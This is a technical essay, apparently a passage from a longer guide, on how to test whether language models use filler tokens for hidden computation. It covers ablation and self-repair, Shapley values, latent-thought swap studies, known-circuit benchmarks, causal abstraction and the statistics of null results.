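The most useful missing experiment is to block the filler tokens from attending to the question in DeepSeek V3 on the equations task. Filler raises accuracy there by about thirty points, so a few hundred questions would be enough to see whether the gain disappears. The mask would have to cover the "Filler:" label as well as the dots, or information from the question could reach the dots through the label. If most of the gain remained, the content that Brauer and colleagues transplanted would have little to do with it.

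The counterpart for Qwen3-235B is a transplant between two different pieces of code, with animal names as filler in both. If the answer moved towards the donor's count, that would show that the filler holds information about the code. A general effect of animal names would be more likely if the answer stayed the same and the gain remained. Running the mask on this task would be another way to test whether the filler holds this information.

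It would also help to repeat the transplants in DeepSeek V3 on two-element questions that it answers correctly only with filler. Some answers change by chance, so the researchers would have to ask each question several times to find the ones that filler reliably helps. They could then use a donor that differs from the target question in both elements to test whether the model combines a transplanted number with one from the target question. If it does, freezing the MLPs at the dots could show whether it combines them there.

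## When removing a position changes nothing

Suppose an experimenter replaces the cache entries of all ten dots with those of a well-matched donor, and the model still correctly answers 80 to the tungsten question. The model may nevertheless use the dots when they are intact. It may have kept a second copy of the numbers at the question, or the computation at the answer position may have compensated for the lost information.

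A second route of this kind is a backup. Some backups are active before the ablation, and others become active only because of it.

### Backup heads and self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes an early example in GPT-2 small. When the model has to name the person who receives an object, a few attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so.

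*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of this recovery. Two other heads normally lower the score of the name that the name movers raise. Without the name movers, these heads have less to counteract, so they lower the score less. This accounts for 39% of the recovery after three name movers are ablated. Other heads contribute little in the intact model but raise the correct name's score after the ablation.

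McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that score changes when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets everything after it respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because ablation also removes input to later layers.

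In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs that normally lower the predicted token's score also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have taught the model to tolerate missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the comparison into a formula:

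self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the ablated head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. Many later heads showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, self-repair was sometimes close to zero and sometimes larger than the head's original effect, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. An average effect near zero can therefore come from large effects in opposite directions on different tokens.

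Part of this self-repair comes from the normalisation before the unembedding, which divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the vector, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the right token's score is 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the ablation makes the other contributions 2% larger. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They advise against zero ablation partly because it changes the size of the vector most.

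Another part comes from later components that cancel earlier ones. If one component adds x to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score drops by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often did much of this cancelling, and that these neurons differed between prompts.

Newer work suggests that such cancelling is routine. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. Ablating a single layer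 at a position can therefore have a small effect because the correction disappears too. In Llama 3.1 8B, corrections were more frequent at numbers, punctuation and line breaks than at most ordinary words, so there is reason to expect them at filler. GPT-2 has backup heads but does not show this pattern, so self-repair must have more than one cause.

Most of these studies ablated heads or layers and measured how much each adds directly to the next token's score. A dot has no direct effect on the answer, because the answer position computes its scores from its own column, so Rushing and Nanda's formula doesn't apply to dots. The causal mask prevents positions before the dots from responding to the ablation, so they can serve as a backup only if they already hold the information. The answer position can compensate, for example by attending more to the question when the dots' new keys match its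 queries less well. This compensation may be one reason the donor's answer so rarely won outright in Brauer and colleagues' transplants.

### Spare routes in the brain

Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when different systems can produce the same behaviour. Price and Friston (2002) point out in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* that the usual methods can miss it. If a patient loses one of two sufficient systems, performance may stay normal. Brain imaging of healthy people may show that both systems are active, but not that either would be enough. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) write in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* that researchers had hoped lesions would identify the regions necessary for a task and imaging would identify the sufficient ones. Because of degeneracy, they had to accept that some tasks may have no region that is both necessary and sufficient.

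In *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021) simulated a person who could repeat spoken words using either a preferred system or a slightly less precise alternative. Without damage, accuracy was 100%. When the researchers disconnected the preferred system, accuracy fell sharply within 50 trials and then partly recovered, averaging 54% over 1,000 trials. The researchers had blocked relearning in the connections, so the recovery came from switching to the alternative after feedback about errors. In another simulation, they also damaged the connections that carry the word from hearing to speaking, but allowed relearning. These connections strengthened slowly over hundreds of trials, and accuracy averaged 29%.

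Partial damage to both systems left accuracy at about 43%, with no recovery. Sajid and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated person being unable to tell which system to use. But this lesion also reduced the precision of the alternative from 0.9 to 0.1, so the comparison does not show that partial damage is worse than complete damage of similar severity.

A language model under ablation cannot recover in either of these ways, because its weights are fixed, it gets no feedback, and each question starts afresh. Any compensation must happen within the forward pass, through connections already formed in training. Testing an animal soon after a lesion limits relearning, though it can also pick up the temporary disruption that Otchy and colleagues found in songbirds. Testing a model immediately does not prevent self-repair. But the model cannot get better at working around an ablation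 with practice, so an experimenter can search for the same backup over thousands of runs.

Backups also complicate the use of double dissociations. In Chater's example, writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve standing up and using the right hand. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can no longer write properly, while a person with injured legs can write from a chair but struggles to pick fruit. The two tasks doubly dissociate even though they normally use the same parts, only because they have backups for different parts.

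The same could happen in the invented experiment with the note about marbles. The dots might normally hold a copy of the 37, with the note as a backup. Ablating the dots would then barely affect the answer about marbles, as observed, even if the model normally uses them for it. If the sum of two atomic numbers has no equally good backup, ablating the dots would damage only that sum.

### Single, joint and averaged effects

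An experimenter can detect redundancy between positions by ablating them together. Suppose accuracy is 0.9 if the model has dot A, dot B or both, and 0.2 if it has neither. Ablating either dot alone leaves accuracy unchanged, but ablating both lowers it by 0.7. In neuroscience, *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses degeneracy to explain joint lesions whose effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

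The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides such a joint effect between the parts. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, apply it to brain regions damaged by strokes. For token positions, one starts with all of them ablated and restores them one at a time. A position's Shapley value is the average amount by which restoring it raises accuracy, over every possible order:

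γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

Here n is the number of positions, R is one of the n! orders, Sᵢ(R) is the set of positions restored before i in that order, and v(S) is the accuracy when only the positions in S are intact.

With two redundant dots, A and B, restoring A first raises accuracy from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Restoring A second adds nothing, because B has already brought accuracy to 0.9. A's average gain is 0.35, and so is B's.

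If the model needs both dots, restoring A first adds nothing and restoring it second adds 0.7, so its Shapley value is again 0.35. The table also includes a case where each dot adds the same amount whether or not the other is there. The interaction is v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

| | Either is enough | Effects add up | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
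| Accuracy with only one | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy with neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cost of ablating one | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Cost of ablating both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Interaction | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Single ablations would make the redundant dots look unused. The joint ablation and the Shapley values show that the dots matter, but each has the same value in all three columns. An experimenter should therefore report single, joint and averaged effects together.

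Ablating pairs of positions can still miss redundant copies of a value. If ten dots each hold a copy of 74, the model may keep answering correctly until the experimenter has ablated all ten. An idle position adds nothing in any combination. A Shapley value of zero doesn't prove that a position is idle, because the position could help in some combinations and do equal harm in others.

Ten dots can be kept or removed in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and an experimenter could test them all. With a hundred dots, it is only practical to sample some of the orders of removal. Zavaglia and colleagues had a harder problem because they could not choose their patients' lesions. Eight regions on each side of the brain gave 256 combinations per side, but their 148 patients had only 77 patterns of damage on the left and 72 on the right, so they had to train a statistical model to predict the missing scores.

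Even testing every combination covers only the positions the experimenter included. If the end of the question holds another copy of 74, all ten dots can have a Shapley value of zero even though the model uses them on every intact run.

### Swapping and removing latent thoughts

Some of the most striking null results come from experiments on latent thoughts. A latent thought is a vector that a specially trained model feeds back to itself in place of a written reasoning step. In the best-known method, Coconut, the model uses the final-layer vector at one position as the input at the next. Unlike a filler dot, each thought begins with the output of a full pass through the layers, so a series of thoughts adds serial depth. Training starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces the steps with latent thoughts.

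In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models to use five latent thoughts, then swapped the thoughts between questions. They did the same with written reasoning. The table gives MMLU accuracy before and after the swap, and the share of answers that changed.

| Model | Written reasoning | Answers changed | Latent thoughts | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
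| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts are placeholders with very limited influence on the answer. The results show that these models did not need the right thoughts on this benchmark. But the swap altered nearly 18% of Llama 3's answers without changing its accuracy, so the thoughts had some influence. To tell whether their content mattered, one would need to know how many answers change after a disturbance of similar size that carries no information about another question.

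The comparison with written reasoning also exaggerates the contrast. Reasoning copied from another question may state that question's answer, which can mislead the model. And the researchers trained the models on logic puzzles but tested them on general knowledge, so the models' thoughts may have contained little that was useful for the test questions.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, object that such results cannot distinguish a model that cannot use its thoughts from one that has another way to answer. They trained versions of GPT-2 small on either a graph puzzle, which requires following links between concepts, or school arithmetic problems, then removed the thoughts at test time. CODI is another way of training latent thoughts, and the last model in the table uses learned pause tokens in place of thoughts.

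| Model | Graph puzzle, with → without | Arithmetic, with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered training schedule | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |

Removing Coconut's thoughts barely affected its performance on the graph puzzle but ruined its arithmetic, so we can't conclude much about latent thoughts in general from one task. The arithmetic result also shows that the method can detect a dependence on thoughts, which makes the lack of effect on the graph puzzle more credible.

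In a second test, Aswal and colleagues checked whether the thoughts influence the answer when they are present. They ran a model on a question with a different answer, restored the original question's activity at certain positions, and measured how far the output moved towards the original. On the graph puzzle, restoring the thoughts had no effect in any of the models. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together had a large effect, and in both Coconut models and in CODI it had a larger effect than restoring the prompt.

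The version of Coconut with the altered schedule is the clearest example of why a removal test can mislead. Its thoughts strongly affect its answers to arithmetic problems, yet removing them raises its accuracy by 8.3 points. Someone who saw only that the model did well without thoughts might wrongly conclude that the thoughts don't affect its answers.

The rise may have happened because the model went back to reasoning in words. Its altered training schedule mixed in other stages 30% of the time, and Coconut's early stages use written steps. Its score without thoughts, 39.1%, is close to the 41.9% that GPT-2 reached when trained on written reasoning alone. Reading the outputs would show whether the model did go back to words. If so, the backup is a visible chain of thought, and the removal test compares two ways of reasoning.

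The evidence for hidden use is weaker on the graph puzzle. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in the thoughts to which the model's error was most sensitive and amplified them by up to 100 times. In Coconut and the pause-token model, this changed more answers than amplifying random directions did. They argue that the thoughts therefore have some influence. But amplifying activity that much can push it far outside its normal range. Since removing the thoughts and restoring them both had almost no effect, these two models probably make little use of them on this puzzle under normal conditions.

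### Improvement after a lesion

Neurologists have also seen performance improve after damage. Zavaglia and colleagues describe the Sprague effect, in which damage to the visual cortex on one side impairs vision, and a second lesion, to the superior colliculus in the midbrain on the other side, partly restores it. The improvement depends on the earlier damage, so it does not show what the colliculus does in an intact brain. Someone who saw only the second lesion could wrongly conclude that the colliculus is bad for vision.

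An improvement after ablating filler dots would be similarly ambiguous. The dots might interfere with the model's computation, later layers might overcorrect for the ablation, or the model might change its method, as the altered version of Coconut may have done. Comparing the ablation's effect with and without other positions intact, and checking whether the model starts to write out its reasoning, would help distinguish these explanations.

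### Latent thoughts about images

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four methods that train models to use latent thoughts as intermediate images. They replaced the thoughts with zeros, random noise or a representation of part of an unrelated picture, or skipped them. For every model on two visual benchmarks, at least one of these changes left accuracy within two points of normal.

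If even one uninformative replacement preserves accuracy, the model does not need the content of its thoughts. Choosing the best of four noisy results makes the loss look somewhat smaller than it is, but the researchers found no model whose accuracy fell significantly under all four replacements. Testing only one replacement can be misleading. On a third benchmark, one version of the Monet model scored 76% normally, 41% with zeros and 78% with no thoughts. The model did not need the thoughts, so the zeros had evidently broken something else.

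The researchers then built cases in which the model needed the thoughts. In one, they trained a model on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes and gave it thoughts derived from a picture of the correct rotation. It scored 86% with these thoughts and 25% to 30% with uninformative ones. Guessing would score 25%. Replacing the thoughts can therefore reveal when a model relies on them.

When the same model had to produce its own thoughts, it scored only 33%. Its thoughts were nearly identical from one puzzle to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The models trained by the four original methods also produced very similar thoughts for different questions. Exchanging two nearly identical vectors changes almost nothing, which is another reason a swap can have no effect. Before interpreting a null result from a transplant, an experimenter should check how much the donor's activity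 differs from the target's.

### When a null result counts

The experiment needs enough questions to detect an effect that would matter. If the intact and ablated models answer the same n questions, and a fraction d of the answers switch between right and wrong, the 95% margin of error on the change in accuracy is about 1.96 × √(d/n) when the change is small. If 10% switch, a hundred questions give a margin of about 6 points, so finding no change does not rule out a loss of 5 points. A margin of 3 points takes about 430 questions, and a margin of 1 point takes about 3,800. Measuring the gap in score between the right answer and its closest competitor can reveal smaller effects.

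*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a chess model with latent thoughts. After reinforcement learning, the model chose a legal move 61% of the time. Removing its thoughts had no statistically significant effect on legality in the first sample, but with ten times as many tests, the small loss became significant. Replacing the thoughts with a fixed vector or adding noise still made no detectable difference, while replacing them with zeros reduced legality to 9%. This suggests that the model benefits slightly from having something at those positions but doesn't need the particular thoughts.

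A null result also needs a positive control, a case where the same intervention should have an effect and does. For filler, this could be the small transformer that Pfau and colleagues trained on the hard version of 3SUM, since it cannot solve the puzzle without its dots. The experimenter should also run a control in the large model, such as transplanting the cache entries of a note that contains a number the question asks for. If that has no effect either, the transplant may not be working.

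The experimenter then has to look for backups. Price and Friston recommend alternating between lesion studies and imaging of both healthy and injured people. In a language model, one could ablate the dots, find the heads or positions whose contribution to the answer grows, ablate those too, and repeat. Each round does more general damage, so it needs a control ablation of similar size elsewhere. One could also disable the repair directly. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from corrupted input, and tests which heads the recovery depends on by making random sets of heads attend equally to all earlier positions.

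Holding later components at their values from the intact run, as Tigges and colleagues did with attention weights, also helps because it prevents those components from responding to the ablation. This shows how much the intact model was using the dots, but it can put the model in an unusual state.

If the experimenter removes the filler dots, the model's most likely backup is the question. The experimenter can block the answer position from attending to the question while still letting the dots attend to it. The table gives invented accuracies for two models that would look the same if the experimenter ablated only the dots.

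| What the answer position can read | Question is a backup for the dots | Dots hold nothing useful |
|---|---|---|
| Question and dots | 80% | 80% |
| Question only | 79% | 79% |
| Dots only | 74% | 3% |
| Neither | 3% | 3% |

Blocking the dots lowers the score by one point in both models. But when the first model cannot attend to the question, the dots alone are almost enough for it to answer. Like the earlier masks, the mask that blocks the dots has to cover the "Filler:" label too.

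The model might score low when the answer position can read only the dots even if the dots hold 74 and 6, because the instruction to add them may be available only from the question. To check, the experimenter can let the answer position read a donor question of the same form, such as gold plus neon, while the dots keep what they read from the original question. If the dots supply both numbers, the answer should move from 89, the donor's answer, towards 80, the original's. If it doesn't move across enough questions, and a positive control works, the dots probably hold no information about the two numbers that the answer position can use.

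## Validating the method and stating the claim

Any of the tests described so far could produce a wrong result for a large model without anyone noticing, because nobody has an independent record of how the model works. Researchers can estimate how often a test fails by running it on models built to work in a known way.

### Models with known workings

Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces such models. A programmer writes an algorithm in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and Tracr compiles it into a transformer's weights. The programmer therefore knows which attention heads and MLPs matter and what each one computes.

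However, compiled models differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, so a test that works on them might fail on more realistic models. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore used compiled models as templates for training more realistic ones. They assigned each part of the compiled model to a part of a new transformer. During training, they replaced the activity at matching parts of both models with activity from another input, and penalised the new model if its output differed from the compiled model's. With this training alone, unassigned parts can still come to affect the output, so the researchers also replaced activity at those parts and penalised any resulting change in the output.

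The resulting benchmark has 86 small transformers. In the models the researchers checked, transplants and mean ablations had an effect almost only when applied to the parts that were supposed to matter, while zero ablation also had effects elsewhere. One likely reason is that training lets an unassigned part contribute a constant to the output, and zeroing removes that constant. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely accurate.

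Testing methods on models with known circuits can settle comparisons that ordinary models leave open. ACDC, which finds important connections by ablating them, had done about as well as subnetwork probing, a gradient-based method, when both were scored against circuits worked out by hand. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). But InterpBench's models have unusually small gradients, possibly because of how they were trained, which may have put subnetwork probing at a disadvantage.

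Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined one model of this kind with four ordinary language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds new cases to InterpBench and notes that no established method yet produces a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Benchmarks for ordinary models therefore measure faithfulness, which is how well a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour when the experimenter ablates everything outside it.

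The more faithful of two circuits can be the wrong one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits and checked whether the more faithful one also agreed more often with the model's answers on new prompts. With resample ablation, it was the wrong circuit in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on four tasks in pretrained language models. On one of those tasks, completing a range of years, the error rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% with zero ablation. The comparison favours resampling, because the researchers also used it to decide which circuit was better. Still, restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors they selected, so the replaced activity around the circuits was partly responsible.

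### A pair of models for filler

InterpBench specifies which heads and MLPs matter, but a filler experiment requires knowing which token positions matter. The same kind of training could produce two small models that give identical answers but use their filler differently. Each model would receive two numbers, three dots as filler, and an answer position.

| | Computing model | Storing model |
|---|---|---|
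| Dot 1 | Holds the first number | Holds the first number |
| Dot 2 | Holds the second number | Holds the second number |
| Dot 3 | Forms the sum | Does nothing useful |
| Answer position | Reads the sum from dot 3 | Reads both numbers and adds them |

Suppose the target is 31 + 5 and the donor is 20 + 7. In the computing model, swapping in the donor's value for what the answer position reads from dot 3 should change the answer from 36 to 27, while the same swap for the other dots or the question should have no effect. In the storing model, the swap at dot 1 should give 20 + 5 = 25, and the swap at dot 3 should have no effect. Training would penalise any other outcome. The researchers should also vary which dots do which job, and the person running the test should not know which kind of model they are testing.

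With 40 models of each kind, one can count how often a test classifies a model as computing at the filler. A false positive is a storing model classified as computing, and a false negative is a computing model classified as storing. The first row of the table follows from the design, because both kinds of model depend on their dots. The figures in the second row are invented.

| Test | Computing models labelled "computing" | Storing models labelled "computing" | False negatives | False positives |
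|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all the dots' activity | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0% | 100% |
| Freeze the dots' MLPs after the numbers arrive | 36 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 10% | 15% |

Ablating all the dots never misses computation but cannot distinguish it from storage. The freezing test is much better, but how often a positive result is correct also depends on how common computation is. A positive result is correct 86% of the time (0.45 ÷ 0.525) if half of all models compute at their filler, but only 40% of the time (0.09 ÷ 0.225) if one in ten does.

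The error rates are uncertain. With 6 errors in 40 models, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. Asking the same 40 models more questions would not narrow that range much, because its width depends on the number of models. The rates also depend on the cut-off, which is how large an effect must be for the test to classify a model as computing. Gupta et al. and Mueller et al. use the AUROC to compare tests without choosing a cut-off. Here it would be the probability that a randomly chosen computing model scores higher than a randomly chosen storing model, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

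We should not trust a test on DeepSeek V3 if it fails on these models. Success on them is weaker evidence that the test will work on DeepSeek V3, because they are small and do only one task. Training with transplants also teaches them to respond cleanly to transplants, which ordinary models never learn to do.

### When researchers know only part of the answer

In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) trained a model the same size as Pfau and colleagues' on the 3SUM puzzle, using lists of seven strings. Each training sequence contained either written steps or filler in their place.

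When the model produced filler, the logit lens showed mostly numbers in the first two layers. Dots began to appear in the third layer and dominated the fourth, where the second-ranked token was often a number from the written reasoning. Bharadwaj then changed the decoding so that the model output the second-ranked token whenever a dot ranked first. This recovered reasoning steps, and the final answers were right more often than when random tokens replaced the dots. He concludes that the model computes in its early layers and then overwrites the results with dots.

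The evidence does not establish this. Training on both formats could lead a model to rank the next written step second, whether or not it needs that step to solve the puzzle with dots. The altered decoding also fed each recovered token back into the model, so the model was then reasoning in writing. Bharadwaj knew the task and one way to solve it, but did not intervene on the model's activity to check how it used the filler.

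The model that Pfau and colleagues trained on lists of twelve is a better test case for false negatives. It depends on its dots, so a test that finds no role for them is probably wrong. But nobody knows which dot forms which sum, so we cannot use the model to check whether a test locates computation correctly.

### Testing a stated algorithm

Geiger and colleagues' causal abstraction framework requires a more precise claim than that a model "computes at the dots". The experimenter specifies a high-level algorithm and an alignment, which assigns each of the algorithm's variables to particular activations in the model. An interchange intervention then sets a variable, in both the algorithm and the model, to the value it would have on another input. The two should produce the same output.

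For the tungsten question, the algorithm could look up F, the first atomic number, and G, the second, and then compute S = F + G. The alignment might assign F to the first few dots, G to the next few and S to the last. If the donor is gold plus neon, the algorithm makes these predictions:

| Variable taken from the donor | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| F | 79 + 6 = 85 |
| G | 74 + 10 = 84 |
| S | 89 |

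If the model used a rival algorithm in which the dots store only F and G, the first two swaps would give the same results. But changing the last dots would leave the answer at 80, so the third swap can distinguish the two algorithms.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the model gives the output predicted by the proposed algorithm. In Brauer and colleagues' transplants with a hundred dots, the model gave the donor's answer in 13% of pairs. An algorithm in which the answer position gets the remembered fact entirely from the filler would therefore score 13%. The filler clearly influenced the answer, but this algorithm is a poor description of how the model produced it.

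Ordinary ablation is the weakest case of causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues represent it with an algorithm that has an input, an output and one yes-or-no variable for whether the ablation took place. The algorithm outputs the model's usual answer if there was no ablation, and the degraded answer the experimenter predicted if there was. It has no variable for 74, 6 or 80, so it can fit the model perfectly whether the dots compute, store or play a structural role.

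Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the hypothesis to choose replacement activity throughout the model. The experimenter takes this activity from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. For example, if the dots supply only the sum, their activity can come from any question whose answer is 80, such as hafnium plus oxygen. Activity that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from any question. The hypothesis passes if the model still performs well.

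But dots that store only the addends would also pass, as they would with any transplant from a donor with the same sum. Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose donors and never intervenes on it, so they represent scrubbing with the same kind of three-variable algorithm as ordinary ablation.

### Several explanations can pass

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each of those could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

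They also tried the opposite approach, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested only two candidate algorithms but found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

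XOR has only four possible inputs, ignoring the noise added in training, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Sums of atomic numbers provide thousands of combinations. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several logic gates at once also had fewer explanations, which suggests that more demanding behaviour helps, though perhaps not enough. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats circuits made of whole model components as non-unique, and leaves open whether the same is true for finer-grained features.

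A flexible alignment makes the problem worse. Researchers often look for a variable in a learned combination of activations, since a model may spread it over many neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an alignment with no limit on its complexity can match any network to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, alignments reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, so the structure came from the alignment and not from anything the models had learned.

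An experimenter who learns an alignment should therefore limit its complexity and run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. Transplanting whole positions avoids this problem because it involves no learned alignment. Rival explanations remain, however, so the most useful next experiment is often a swap for which two of them predict different answers.

### Paired questions

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions rises from 50% to 53% with filler. If each condition had used a separate set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

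√(0.50 × 0.50/1000 + 0.53 × 0.47/1000) ≈ 0.022

and dividing the difference by it would give z = 0.03/0.022 ≈ 1.3. By convention, a result is significant if z is above 1.96, so this gain could easily be chance.

But filler experiments normally ask the same questions in both conditions. Suppose 90 answers change from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong. The other 850 don't favour either condition. McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed:

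z = (90 − 60)/√(90 + 60) ≈ 2.4

The gain is now significant, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 5.4 points. If 265 answers had improved and 235 had worsened, the gain would still be 3 points, but z would be only 1.3.

The bootstrap is more flexible. The experimenter draws 1,000 questions from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result, keeping each question's measurements together. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. Aswal and colleagues used this method alongside McNemar's test. The bootstrap can also compare the damage from ablating the dots with the damage from ablating control positions. Testing each effect separately is not enough, because one can be significant and the other not, even when the two are nearly equal.

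Both methods assume that the questions are independent. Testing one question with three donors does not produce three independent results, so Geng and colleagues averaged over donors before averaging over prompts. If tungsten appears in fifty questions, all fifty may depend on how well the model retrieves one fact. In that case, resampling elements is safer than resampling individual questions.

### Choosing positions and layers on separate data

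Ablating each of ten dots in each of 60 layers gives 600 results. Even if no ablation had a real effect, about 15 would show a significant loss of accuracy by chance. If the results were independent, the largest z would typically be about 3, which in the paired example means a loss of nearly 4 points. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the actual largest z would be somewhat smaller.

Measuring the selected ablation once on new questions, ideally ones with new elements, removes this bias. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for their benchmark, and for one task it contains names that do not appear in the public training and test data. It also helps to check whether the same positions stand out in different random parts of the selection data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly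 well on that benchmark.

The experimenter should also decide in advance how large an effect would support the claim. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that when a claim misses a numerical threshold set before the analysis, it has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one.

### A ladder of claims

The table gives the least evidence that would justify each of four claims about filler positions.

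| Claim | Least evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The positions matter. | A matched replacement there changes more answers than one at control positions, on questions not used to choose the positions. | Whether they hold anything about the question |
| Question-specific content there matters. | Transplants move the answer towards the one the donor's content predicts, and control transplants do not. | Where the model formed that content |
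| New values form there. | Transplanting one addend within the filler produces the new sum, freezing the later dots' MLPs prevents it, and the test has low error rates on known models. | Whether the model could form them elsewhere |
| The model cannot do the task without them. | Accuracy stays low without filler despite serious attempts to raise it by other means. | What the model does at the positions |

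A transplant needs good negative controls to support the claim about content. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses donors that follow the same rule with different random tokens, and transplants the same number of randomly chosen heads. The equivalent controls in a filler experiment would be donors of the same form with unrelated numbers, and transplants at control positions.

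The last claim is independent of the one before it, since a model can move work to the dots without needing them, or need them only for storage. It is also the hardest to support, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed if the question appears twice or the examples change. Pfau and colleagues have unusually good evidence for their small architecture, since training it much longer without dots did not help.

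Failing to meet one of these standards does not prove the opposite claim. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a failed transplant does not show that the activity is irrelevant, so a null result still needs joint ablations and positive controls.

To let others judge which claim the evidence supports, a report should disclose:

- the exact model, its numerical precision and the software or service that ran it;
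- the full prompts, including the examples, any label before the filler, and the number of filler tokens;
- which positions, layers and activations the researchers replaced, what they put there, and which prompts the averages or donors came from;
- how they chose the positions and layers, and the results for every set they tried;
- how many answers improved and how many got worse, and how many outputs the researchers discarded and why;
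- the results of all controls, including a positive control for any null result;
- the test's error rates on known models, or a statement that nobody has measured them;
- the complexity of any learned alignment, and its score on an untrained model;
- the thresholds set in advance, and any later changes to them;
- the rival explanations that would also have passed the tests.
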